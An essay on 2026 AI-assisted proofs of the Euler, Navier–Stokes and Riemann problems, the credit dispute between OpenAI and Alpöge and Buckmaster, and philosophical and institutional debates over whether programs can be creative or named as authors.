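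Those people were Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with him in a personal capacity. They had worked on the problem for about a year, using Claude and Codex. Late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, they announced that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. This is known as the forced Euler problem, while OpenAI's agents had solved the unforced version.

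The strategy came from neither the pair nor a language model but from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had spent several years developing it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis, written when most others in the field relied on computer simulations. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a rough force.

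Their method builds a solution in layers. As Tao (2026) explains, each layer adds a small, rapidly varying wave to a slower flow. The slower flow makes the wave grow exponentially, so that it dominates by the time the next layer is added. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough. The official Millennium problem requires a smooth force, so this was the remaining gap.

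Alpöge and Buckmaster closed it for the Euler equations, with a great deal of help from AI. They openly credit the earlier work, and the abstract of their paper *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing* opens by naming Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme. Buckmaster has said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

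By 22 August, the pair had a version that passed Lean's checks, but it was barely readable. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had intended to rewrite everything before publishing, but felt they had to publish early when OpenAI heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop".

Credit for the forced Euler result is largely undisputed. The strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, Alpöge and Buckmaster chose to pursue it, and the models supplied much of the argument. OpenAI has recognised the pair's priority.

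### Did their work help OpenAI?

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned its attention to forcing only after hearing about his work. He had also put drafts of the project into Codex. The Pioneer reported that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He has said he isn't accusing anyone of anything.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and says that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. On 8 September it added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. On 10 September, after an investigation, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the result in any way, including through training. Those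 two months include August, when the pair verified their proof of forced Euler.

Accounts also differ on how OpenAI behaved once the two sides were in touch. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

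We would need to know what went into the model's training to check the claim about Codex, and what prompts OpenAI sent, and when, to check the claim about forcing. Statements C and D have been public since 2000, so anyone who tried all four statements would have tried them too. The agents' first success was also a blowup without a force, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't interested only in forcing. However, OpenAI moved most of its effort to Navier–Stokes partway through, and it was already responding to a rumour about the pair.

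We can also look for signs of borrowing in the proof. Quanta Magazine reported in September that both teams had relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But by mid-October, several groups of experts who had read OpenAI's proof thought it did not follow the two mathematicians' approach. According to IT之家's account of Scientific American's reporting, the mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora said that the similarities may be mostly superficial, and that OpenAI may have published before it understood its own proof.

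If these experts are right, OpenAI's model is less likely to have copied the pair's argument, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would have a weaker claim to OpenAI's proof than to forced Euler. The pair's progress might still have shown OpenAI where to look.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* complicates this a little. Its sections start with a localised wave on a smooth flow, then amplify the wave and repeat the construction, which sounds a lot like Tao's description of the Madrid method. OpenAI gave this Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so parts of the Madrid method may have reached them that way. That would be ordinary use of published work, provided OpenAI cited it.

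The dispute was still open in November, when Im (2026) pointed out in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* that researchers may have no clear way to tell whether a company has used their unpublished work.

Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist who had used Claude for his unpublished work, made a similar complaint about Anthropic in September. Anthropic was therefore the accused in this dispute, while one of its employees was on the accusing side in the other. There is less evidence about what happened in the biology case. Mathematicians who prove the same theorem independently usually do it in different ways, so we can compare their proofs. But the repeating pattern beside the enzyme's gene is the same whoever finds it, so the finding doesn't show whether Claude got there alone.

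### What a computer check leaves open

OpenAI's main evidence that its Navier–Stokes proof is correct is the Lean version. If Lean accepts the code, the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Anyone who wants to learn from the written proof also has to confirm that it makes the same argument as the code.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that OpenAI's written proof and its Lean proof don't match. He blames the translation of ordinary mathematical English, which is often ambiguous, into code. His objection doesn't show that the theorem is false. If the code proves the right statement, the problem is solved even if the written proof is full of mistakes. But the 166-page written proof would then be a poor guide to what the computer checked, and mathematicians would still have to work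 out why the theorem is true.

In October, experts found the written proof hard to read, and mathematicians disagreed about whether OpenAI had solved the problem, according to The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said his company preferred to work with mathematicians to understand how an answer was reached, instead of producing one "out of the blue". He leads a competitor, but many mathematicians had the same complaint, especially after OpenAI released hundreds more results that month.

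On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes, again written with a lot of AI assistance. They claim that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. This would be stronger than OpenAI's result because it would also disprove the idea that an undisturbed fluid always stays smooth. Five days later, the proof still depended on a numerical certificate they had not released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

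On 20 November, the day the Navier–Stokes paper appeared, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed the latest results in order of how well people had digested them, with unforced Euler first. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written what Tao describes as a human-readable proof of that result, along with a Lean version. OpenAI had announced the same result earlier, in September.

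The evidence for these results varies a good deal. Lean has checked proofs of both the forced and unforced Euler results, and the unforced result also has a readable proof. The forced Navier–Stokes result has a Lean proof from OpenAI, but experts were still working through it in October. The unforced Navier–Stokes result was only a claim in late November.

None of them has won the Clay Institute's prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

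### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is roughly the claim that the prime numbers are spread out as evenly as possible.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists their checks. The library already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the result. This is much better evidence than a company's report that its model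 has checked its own proof.

One persistent critic claims that the code doesn't prove the hypothesis, but experts haven't been persuaded. In early December, Singal reported in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that, as far as the experts were concerned, everything had held up.

We know more about who checked the proof than about who found it. Alpöge says he chose the approach by steering the work toward a situation like a simpler one he already understood. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in another branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. The chain needed about √X links to deal with numbers up to X, according to the part of Alpöge's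 note that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He had asked Claude to write the proof in words, but the result was more than 250,000 pages long and, he thought, unreadable. Claude could find and formalise the argument but couldn't explain it to him.

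Alpöge's account is detailed and generous, but he is the only witness, and he works for the company that makes Claude. He hasn't released his prompts or said how much computing power he used, so it remains unclear "exactly who did what", as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* puts it. Lean's volunteers congratulated Alpöge without mentioning Claude, while the newspaper's headline credits AI "and This Human". A computer check can't show which of them is closer to the truth, because the result would be the same whoever had written the code.

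The question is harder to answer because Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI. Months earlier, he had shown other mathematicians a draft of about 900 pages, which he says is far from ready.

If Masullo eventually repairs his manuscript, the Riemann hypothesis would probably have been proved even without Claude. That would count against Claude on the test in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, which is whether the discovery needed the machine. But if "the discovery" means any proof of the hypothesis, Claude's credit for its work in November would depend on whether Masullo can fix his manuscript next year, which can't be right. It makes more sense to ask whether this particular proof would have existed without Claude, and on Alpöge's account it probably wouldn't have.

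### Where are the programmers?

| | Sphere packing (August) | Forced Navier–Stokes (September) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed the problem | Generations of geometers | The Clay Institute, building on a question from 1934 | Riemann |
| Chose the direction | OpenAI's staff chose the problem | OpenAI's staff chose the statements and moved the agents | Alpöge |
| Supplied earlier ideas | Cohn, Elkies, Miller and others | Disputed | Stepanov and many others |
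| Produced the argument | Astra | A group of about 10,000 agents | Alpöge and Claude, in unknown shares |
| Checked it | Astra, in Lean | GPT-6 Astra, in Lean; outside experts were still reading in October | Dozens of outsiders, with several proof checkers |
| Explained it | OpenAI's staff, with Astra | Experts are still trying | Nobody yet |

The engineers who trained the models don't appear in the table, and hardly anyone has complained about that. Miller, Fournier-Facio and Mestre want recognition for earlier human work. Buckmaster does too, and he objects to how OpenAI chose its direction. None of them argues that a theorem belongs to the people who programmed Astra or Claude.

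One problem for the view that a machine's discoveries belong to its programmer is that the engineers did the same work for sphere packing as for soficity, and for every letter a customer asks the model to write. Their work helps explain why the model could prove hard theorems at all, but not why it had a particular idea. Miller's 2016 paper does help explain a particular idea, because the sphere-packing proof uses a step from it. Similarly, the decision to give some agents statements C and D helps explain why they proved those statements and not something else.

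The engineers may still have made the largest difference. If Brown is right that the model mattered more than the number of agents, training a better model did more for the Navier–Stokes result than anything the staff did in the 88 hours. That is an engineering achievement, as Deep Blue was. The same programmers can also serve competing teams, since OpenAI's engineers built one of the tools that Alpöge and Buckmaster used to prove forced Euler.

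## Must a creator want or understand anything?

Even if the engineers didn't have the ideas in these proofs, many philosophers would deny that a program can be creative, however good its output, because it doesn't want anything. They accept the agency condition, the claim that only something acting on its own intentions can be creative.

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in the preprint *Creativity Reconsidered*, argue against requiring a creator to have intentions. They explain that supporters of this requirement usually mean conscious intentions. On this view, a creator has to be aware of a goal, want it and act to reach it. Few people think that today's programs do this. Some philosophers add a separate requirement, that a creator understand what it is making. Someone can want a cure for malaria without understanding the disease, and a chess coach can understand a position without wanting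 either side to win.

### The spilled paint

The best-known example in favour of the agency condition comes from the philosopher Berys Gaut. Suppose you accidentally knock over some paints in a studio, and they spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful painting. The result is new, valuable and surprising, but we wouldn't call you creative, because it was pure luck. Gaut says a tree with an elegant canopy isn't creative either, since it has no beliefs or desires and so doesn't act at all.

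He doesn't rule out luck altogether, as Helliwell notes in *Can AI create with flair*. That is wise, because luck plays a part in many discoveries. In 1928 a mould happened to grow on one of Alexander Fleming's culture plates and killed the bacteria around it. Fleming had nothing to do with that, but we credit him for noticing the clear patch and working out that the mould was producing an antibacterial substance.

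Nearly everyone agrees with Gaut about the paint, but the example doesn't show that creativity requires intention. You didn't mean to make a painting, but you also couldn't do it again. If you kicked over the paints another hundred times, you would get a mess every time. To find out whether the intention or the ability matters, we need cases that have one without the other.

| | Could do it again | Fluke |
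|---|---|---|
| Intended | A good painter at work | Throwing paint with your eyes shut, and getting lucky |
| Not intended | NASA's antenna program, if programs intend nothing | The spilled paint |

The person who throws paint with her eyes shut intends to make a beautiful painting, but she hasn't shown much creativity if she gets one. So intention isn't enough for creativity, and at least part of our objection to calling the spill creative is that it was a fluke.

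NASA's program produced another good antenna when the requirements changed, and AlphaEvolve did well on most of the problems it was given. Gaut can still deny that these programs are creative, but their repeated success means he can't dismiss their results as accidents, as he did with the paint.

Success on varied tasks, which we can test, is stronger evidence than a single success such as Price's. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed on a thousand problems of similar difficulty, its proof would look more like luck.

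### Is "creative" a word of praise?

In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes defend the agency condition without appealing to accidents. They argue that to call something creative is to praise it, and that we can properly praise people only for what they are responsible for. Their evidence is that "That sunset is creative" sounds close to nonsense, and that "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" sounds like a contradiction.

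They also look at how people defend such judgements. In their example, Maggie calls Jackson Pollock's painting *White Light* creative. When Phil asks why, she will probably talk about how Pollock threw and dripped paint onto a canvas on the floor, and what he wanted to express by doing so. They conclude that even a judgement about a painting is partly a judgement about how somebody made it.

That is good evidence that we care how things come about, but weaker evidence that we care about intentions in particular. Paul and Stokes mention that Pollock claimed to go into a kind of trance, and that he left handprints, footprints and cigarette butts in the paint without noticing. If Maggie cites these details, she defends her judgement partly by pointing to things Pollock didn't intend.

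Paul and Stokes acknowledge the gap, list several other accounts of the right kind of process, and invite readers to substitute whichever they prefer. The psychologist Teresa Amabile requires that there be no clear path to the solution beforehand, which excludes long multiplication but not a heuristic search. Donald Campbell and Dean Keith Simonton require some blind variation followed by selection, which is nearly how NASA's program works. Maria Kronfeldner requires spontaneity, meaning that the result must be partly independent of the maker's intentions and previous knowledge, so it counts against a work if it came out exactly as planned.

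The sunset isn't a fair test either. It isn't creative, but it also doesn't solve any problem, and today's is much like yesterday's. Evolution is a better test because it has produced wings, eyes and echolocation. Pearson and colleagues point to the philosophers Adrian Currie and Derek Turner, who call evolution creative while accepting that it has no conscious intentions. Currie and Turner mean this literally, which answers a reply Paul and Stokes could make, that calling evolution creative is a figure of speech like calling the sea angry. People who call the sea angry take it back if asked whether they mean it.

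Paul and Stokes also imagine a world whose inhabitants produce artworks and useful tools by instinct, as easily as we breathe and with no intention. They think this world would contain no creativity. Perhaps so, but its inhabitants also never try anything that doesn't work, whereas a search program often does and discards most of its attempts. If we add trial, error and rejection to the instinctive world, it starts to look like evolution, and it's much less obvious that nothing creative happens there.

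We admire a singer for her voice as well as for her years of practice, although she is responsible only for the practice. Pearson and colleagues suggest that when we call a program creative, we approve of what it can do without implying that it deserves anything. They add that people also call torture devices creative without meaning it as praise.

If "creative" means deserving credit, then Paul and Stokes are right that a program can't be creative unless it is responsible for what it does. But an idea could still originate with a program that deserves no credit for it.

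### Has the word changed?

An argument that relies on a phrase sounding odd can go out of date as usage changes. Pearson and colleagues tried to find out whether this one has. They counted how often the phrase "creative AI" appeared in Google's collection of digitised books up to 2022, and compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". Use of "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. They also found a recent rise, in figures up to 2022, in News on the Web, a collection of 23.5 billion words from online newspapers and magazines.

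They admit that these counts are suggestive at best. The phrase might appear in a sentence denying that creative AI is possible, or in a neutral report of the debate. Even writers who use it approvingly may not have thought about it much.

There are other reasons for caution. People wrote far more about AI of every kind after 2017, so the phrase could have become more common even if writers were no more likely than before to call any particular system creative. Dividing by the number of times they mentioned AI would have helped. The adjective may also mean different things in the two kinds of phrase, since a creative musician is a musician with ideas, while creative software is usually software for designers. The figures end in 2022, so they include very little written after ChatGPT came out that November.

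Caterina Moruzzi asked people more directly in a survey that Pearson and colleagues describe. Respondents rated artificial agents well below humans for both agency and creativity, and those who gave higher ratings for one tended to do so for the other. We would expect this if people were applying the agency condition, but also if some people were simply more impressed by machines than others.

Defenders of the view that creativity requires intentions sometimes say that people call programs creative only because they mistake them for conscious beings. A 2025 survey makes this less plausible, since it found that most people in the United States don't believe that AI is conscious. But the people who call programs creative may be among those who do. Philosophers who call programs creative while denying that they have intentions are clearer counterexamples, though they are not typical speakers.

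### Creativity as an ability

One of these philosophers, Peter Langland-Hassan, begins *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* by distinguishing writing rules for a program from training it. If a person or computer only follows somebody else's list of instructions, he says, the novelty is in the list, because its writer must already have had all the interesting outputs in mind. This goes too far, since nobody at IBM had Deep Blue's moves in mind. His point about training is stronger. A network that has learned to generate pictures of goats follows some rule for making them look like goats, but no one gave it that rule, and no one may ever know it.

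Langland-Hassan compares the network to a guitar to show how an output can be neither intended nor accidental. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise, which is no accident even though the guitar doesn't intend it. Training tunes a network's parameters in the same way, and genes and experience have tuned the songwriter Neil Young. Because of that tuning, Young can write a song he never planned without it being an accident.

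Pearson and colleagues object that something can be well tuned and still produce nothing new, like a guitar that plays the same chord every time, and that a single good result might be a fluke. They keep the idea of tuning but argue that creativity is an ability. On their view, when we call something creative, we infer that the way it is organised has already produced something new and valuable, could do so again, and does not do so at random. A monkey that occasionally types a good poem by chance is therefore not creative.

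On this view, intentions matter less because they are only one kind of evidence that a maker has an ability. If a potter says she is going to make a blue bowl and then makes one, we have good reason to think she can make bowls. Her explanation afterwards of how she did it is also evidence. We might also see repeated successes, see the maker change course when it meets an obstacle, or know that somebody designed it for the purpose. Pearson and colleagues say that if a black box kept producing masterpieces, we would call it creative even if it could never tell us what it meant to do.

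Some people succeed only once. Emily Brontë, for example, published a single novel, *Wuthering Heights*. Pearson and colleagues reply that a novel contains countless smaller creative achievements, that Brontë planned hers and overcame difficulties in writing it, and that she could almost certainly have written another if she had lived longer. A long proof might be evidence of ability for the same reason, if its steps don't all follow a known pattern.

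Langland-Hassan offers some evidence that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a general ability of this sort. Researchers gave it a standard creativity test, which asks for things like unusual uses for an object, and compared eight sessions with the answers of 24 undergraduates. Its best session matched or beat the best student for the number, variety and originality of its ideas. Langland-Hassan says that anyone who still denies that GPT-4 displays creativity must take the awkward position that the test isn't valid, or is valid only for people. But it isn't very awkward to say that a test is valid only for people. Repeating a long list of numbers is a good test of a person's memory, for example, but a tape recorder can do it without being intelligent.

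The ability view explains the spilled paint well, but it may count too many things as creative. Pearson and colleagues want the maker to succeed "in a goal-directed (i.e., non-random) fashion", which treats the two as the same. Evolution isn't random, because selection favours some variants over others, but it has no goal. If the ability requires a goal, evolution isn't creative, though they say it is. If the ability only has to be non-random, a cloud may be creative, since it reliably produces snowflakes that are new and beautiful. They could answer that a cloud doesn't adapt when something gets in its way, but on their view no single kind of evidence is necessary.

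We also have to decide what has the ability. Almost anyone could have taken Price's place, so the ability to find that proof wasn't his. But when AlphaEvolve did better because an expert used it, some of the ability belonged to the expert and the program together.

### Could the intention belong to people?

A defender of the agency condition can agree that a program's output is creative and still deny that the program is. The intention may come from the people involved. Stokes and Paul take this view of an image generator, and expect us to acknowledge the creativity of the programmers and perhaps of the users who wrote the prompts. Others would include the people who selected the training data.

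Pearson and colleagues object that none of these people could have pictured what the program would produce. Prompts are usually short, and some image services use a language model to rewrite them, which leaves even less of the user's own thought. Programmers often don't foresee the results at all. Pearson and colleagues allow that an artist who builds a small model and then prompts it herself may be an exception.

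The same doubt is much older than today's image generators. The philosopher of art Arthur Danto imagined a machine that grinds out fugues like sausages. According to Linson's *Machine art or machine artists?*, Danto thought the machine's user would have a very different relationship to its fugues than Bach had to his.

But failing to foresee a result can't make the difference. Huovinen (2011), in *On Attributing Artistic Creativity*, argues that artists never fully control their materials, and that many don't want to. Watercolour runs, for example, and the painter is often glad it did. Lichtman didn't have his proof in mind when he set out to find it, either.

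Lichtman and Price both began with the general intention of getting a proof, but they differed in what they did next. Price sent his prompt and waited, while Lichtman had to choose an idea, see where it failed and decide what to try instead. A painter works in a similar way when she watches the watercolour run and tilts the paper.

A general intention isn't enough to make someone the author of a work. Pope Julius II intentionally had Michelangelo paint the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, and we can give him credit for that, but it doesn't make him the painter. In the same way, the intention to "find a proof" is enough for us to say that Price got the conjecture proved, but not that he is the author of the proof. A theorem can have many proofs, and the author of one is whoever came up with that particular argument. Price's intention would have fitted any of them, so it can't explain why he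 got this one.

A person's share can also fall somewhere in between. Alpöge says that much of the structure of the Riemann proof was his idea. OpenAI's staff steered more than Price did, but less of what they decided ended up in the proof.

Some writers suggest that the intention is spread over everyone involved, including programmers, data curators and users, so no one person needs to have had all of it. Pearson and colleagues reply that this clashes with a growing intuition that the creativity lies in the AI systems themselves. This reply is weak because we know so little about who has that intuition.

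A better one comes from thinking about when we do spread authorship around. Nobody on a film set intends every detail of the film, yet we happily say that the crew made it. One person meant the lighting to look like that, and another meant the scene to end there. Their intentions add up to a film because, between them, they cover most of what is in it. Nobody seems to have intended the step in Price's proof that mathematicians hadn't tried, and adding more people doesn't help. A thousand people who didn't have an idea still didn't have it. (If the step turns up in an old paper, then somebody did have it, and the spread-out view is still wrong, because we should credit that person.)

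In *Can Machines Create Art?*, Coeckelbergh (2016) calls a human programmer "the creator of the code, not of the work of art", and says the algorithm makes the work. He compares this with the belief that a creator made human beings, who then create things of their own. He concludes that some of the creativity has "migrated to the technology", particularly when the program can learn.

Coeckelbergh is right that making a program and making its output are different acts, but whatever makes a work may not be the source of its creativity. In Coeckelbergh's sense, AARON made its drawings, but most of their originality came from Cohen's rules. Coeckelbergh's distinction works better for AlphaZero, which had no such rules to follow.

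### Does a discoverer have to understand the discovery?

Gaut also requires what he calls "flair". A creative person must act on purpose, but must also understand the subject, judge whether a rule applies, and know when to carry on, change direction or stop. Someone who uses a technique by rote lacks flair, even if the technique works.

We can investigate whether a program understands anything without deciding whether it wants anything. Halina (2021) does this for AlphaGo in *Insightful artificial intelligence* by applying the standards psychologists use for animals. In a well-known experiment with people, participants must fix a lit candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. They can do this by tacking the box to the wall and standing the candle on it, but this is hard to see if they think of the box only as a container.

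Psychologists think insight of this kind depends on two capacities. One is the ability to try out actions in your head before acting. In one study, a raven faced food hanging on a long string. After a few pecks at the string, it pulled up a length, stepped on it, reached down for more, and continued this way for about 30 steps without a mistake until it had the food. It seemed to have worked out the method in advance. The other is the ability to apply general knowledge about objects, such as that boxes are rigid, to a new situation.

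Halina thinks AlphaGo has something like the capacity to try out actions, because it searches through possible moves before it plays. But it lacks general knowledge. A person who knows that a box is rigid can use it as a shelf, a step or a doorstop, whereas AlphaGo can't use what it has learned about Go for anything else.

She concludes that AlphaGo reaches new and valuable moves by a process that differs from an animal's and has its own strengths. She does not conclude that AlphaGo is uncreative. Go players have a proverb that the second line from the edge is the route to defeat, but AlphaGo introduced a sequence of repeated moves along that line, now known as the giant crawl. A player who had absorbed the proverb might never have tried it.

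It is harder to call the language models that prove theorems narrow, since the same model can also write code and explain a tax form. But we can easily overestimate how much something understands. In 2002 a crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She had never handled wire before, and she seemed to understand what hooks are for. However, she sometimes bent one end of a tool and then tried to use the other. Researchers later found that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild, so she may have been using a routine she was born with.

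A language model's training text can mislead us in the same way. Before we credit a model with insight, we need to know whether the clever step was already part of its repertoire, which is why Mossel complains about the secrecy of training data. The psychologists offer a good guide to a fair test. They choose problems the animal can't have met before, give it no chance to practise, and check whether it understands why its method works.

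Even if a model understands its methods, it may not see why its result matters. Some people think that seeing this separates a discovery from an output. They have a point about the program that prints every possible proof, but a discoverer doesn't have to know from the start why a result matters. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up a hiss in a radio antenna and tried hard to get rid of it, even clearing out the pigeons nesting there. They didn't know what it was, but they realised that it needed explaining. Physicists at Princeton later told them that it was probably radiation left over from the Big Bang. We still say that Penzias and Wilson discovered it, and they won a Nobel Prize.

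How much a program has to judge what is worth pursuing depends on the task. Riemann and generations of mathematicians after him had already established why his hypothesis matters, so Claude needed only a proof. Anthropic's agents had more to do in their DNA search, because something had to pick out one pattern as worth a closer look. Lenat did much of this judging for AM when he recognised rows of Ts as numbers.

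Discovering that something is true is also different from discovering why. If we accept the computer checks, we now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, although no one can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. It would be strange to say that nobody and nothing has discovered this. But if someone finds out why the argument works, that will be another discovery, and mathematicians may care about it more.

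Art is different, because what a work means can depend on who made it. Linson considers a robot that generates random melodies and happens to produce the tune of "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer". The robot can't be referring to the song, and neither could Bach have been if he had written the same notes two centuries before the song existed. Linson argues that making art requires a conscience, and therefore consciousness. Whether or not he is right, the same argument wouldn't work for mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or whether they were conscious.

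### Disagreeing about programs and disagreeing about words

Suppose we had a complete record of how GPT-5.4 Pro found its proof, and knew that it could solve many similar problems, that no person had supplied the key step, and that the model wasn't conscious of anything. Gaut would still have to say that the model wasn't creative, and Pearson and colleagues could say that it was. No further experiment would settle the disagreement, because it would be only about what "creative" means.

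If we learned that the model was conscious after all and had wanted to find the proof, Gaut would have a reason to change his mind, but Pearson and colleagues would not need to change theirs. Gaut's verdict on a particular program therefore depends on a fact about it, although he cares about that fact because of his view of what "creative" means. At present nobody knows how to establish the fact. Some philosophers avoid this difficulty by saying that a system can have intentions without being conscious if it pursues goals in the right way, but they then have to persuade Gaut's side to use "intention" that way. The philosopher Tom McClelland calls the result a "dialectical stalemate".

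Halina's claim about AlphaGo is easier to check, because we can test whether a program can use what it has learned in a new domain by giving it a task there. The claim that a program's intentions come from people is harder to classify. With a good enough record, we could find out who chose the problem, who suggested the method and who knew of neither. We would still have to decide how much a person has to choose before we call the proof hers, which is already difficult when a supervisor gives a student a very good hint.

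## Whom do journals, courts and patent offices name?

Journals have to name authors and patent offices have to decide who gets a patent, even though philosophers still disagree about creativity. Most of these institutions name only people, though often for reasons that have little to do with who had the idea.

In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, mathematicians say that credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems", because AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. The declaration grew out of a workshop in Leiden in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

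The declaration also holds human authors alone responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for citing earlier work. They should disclose the tools they used, try to find the sources that made the result possible, and say so in the paper if they can't find them. Such a search would have found Miller's paper on sphere packing.

The human labour behind a proof is a good reason to credit the people who did it, but it doesn't show that the program contributed nothing or settle which people to name. An AI-generated proof's human authors may have contributed less to it than Miller did.

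When OpenAI announced its ten results on 1 August, it expressed deep respect for the declaration's signatories but disagreed with them. It wrote that putting people's names on a proof that came wholly from an AI system would misrepresent what the system had done and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". Its staff would take responsibility for the proofs but didn't claim to have found them.

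According to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, one of the declaration's authors called it "very clever and extremely political" for OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. Crediting Astra was certainly not much of a sacrifice for a company that was preparing it as its next major model. But a statement can be good advertising and still be true. (Michael Harris, the Columbia mathematician who writes the newsletter, ran OpenAI's statement through a program that detects AI writing. It attributed the sentence about misrepresenting authorship to an AI and the rest to people, though Harris has no opinion on how reliable the program is.)

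### An author as someone who can answer

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took a position on AI authorship less than three months after ChatGPT came out. COPE (2023) says that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. They also can't declare conflicts of interest or manage licence agreements, because they aren't legal entities. COPE holds the human authors responsible for the whole paper, including anything an AI tool produced. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement, according to the society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

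The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that publishes many journals and conference papers, requires every author to be an identifiable human, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and to take full responsibility for everything in the paper (ACM, 2023).

None of this depends on whether a program can have an original idea. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis without help would still fail COPE's test, as would a model that only corrected the spelling.

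An essay in Social Europe argues that an author is whoever can answer for a work. It begins with a Danish entrepreneur who had used AI while writing his autobiography. A culture minister told him on television that he hadn't written it himself. The essay replies that no writer is the sole source of a text, since we all write in a language we didn't invent. Its test for authorship is whether the writer can understand the work, judge it, redirect it and defend what remains on the page.

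The essay cites a study of 70 clinicians working through diagnostic cases. They averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when an AI gave a second opinion after their own, and 85% when the AI went first and they evaluated its answer. Even when the AI goes first, the doctor still answers for the diagnosis. Most patients would prefer a better diagnosis reached this way to a worse one the doctor made alone.

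This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it requires more than a signature. *What Makes Creation Human?* sets a stricter standard, under which a person's reasons must shape the work and stay open to revision as it develops, and she must be able to reject the system's default direction. Having the initial idea or making the final selection isn't enough. Alpöge meets this standard for the overall approach of the Riemann proof, but probably not for the parts he admits he doesn't yet understand. OpenAI's staff can promise to correct any errors in the August proofs, but by their own account they didn't shape the arguments.

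ACM's rules also show that answerability and authorship can be separated. If an author dies before publication, her name can stay on the paper with her family's permission, although she can no longer answer for it. ACM may also move someone who is serving a publication ban to the acknowledgements, even if he contributed enough to be an author.

A reader of Harris's newsletter used the same rules to argue for letting an AI be a co-author. Since every human author already takes responsibility for the whole paper, someone would still answer for every part of it if the AI were named too. Another reader thought that credit should go to whoever will take the blame, and that holding software accountable is pointless because it makes no difference to the software. Linking credit to blame gives people a reason to check their work. That supports a rule for choosing authors, but it doesn't show who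 found the proof.

### Is authorship a political choice?

Some prominent mathematicians haven't signed the Leiden Declaration because of what it says about authorship. One of them, Tim Gowers, attended the workshop that led to it. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and formalises its solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts them. He says a human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for.

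Gowers thinks no human should get the credit for the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which an AI model produced. He accepts that the model used difficult mathematics by people, and that other people did a wonderful job of explaining the proof. He suggests that if theorems stopped belonging to mathematicians, we might get used to it, as we have to stars that aren't named after astronomers.

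He may be too quick to say nobody would be responsible, since someone still has to check that the formal statement is the right one. But checking it doesn't make that person the source of the proof.

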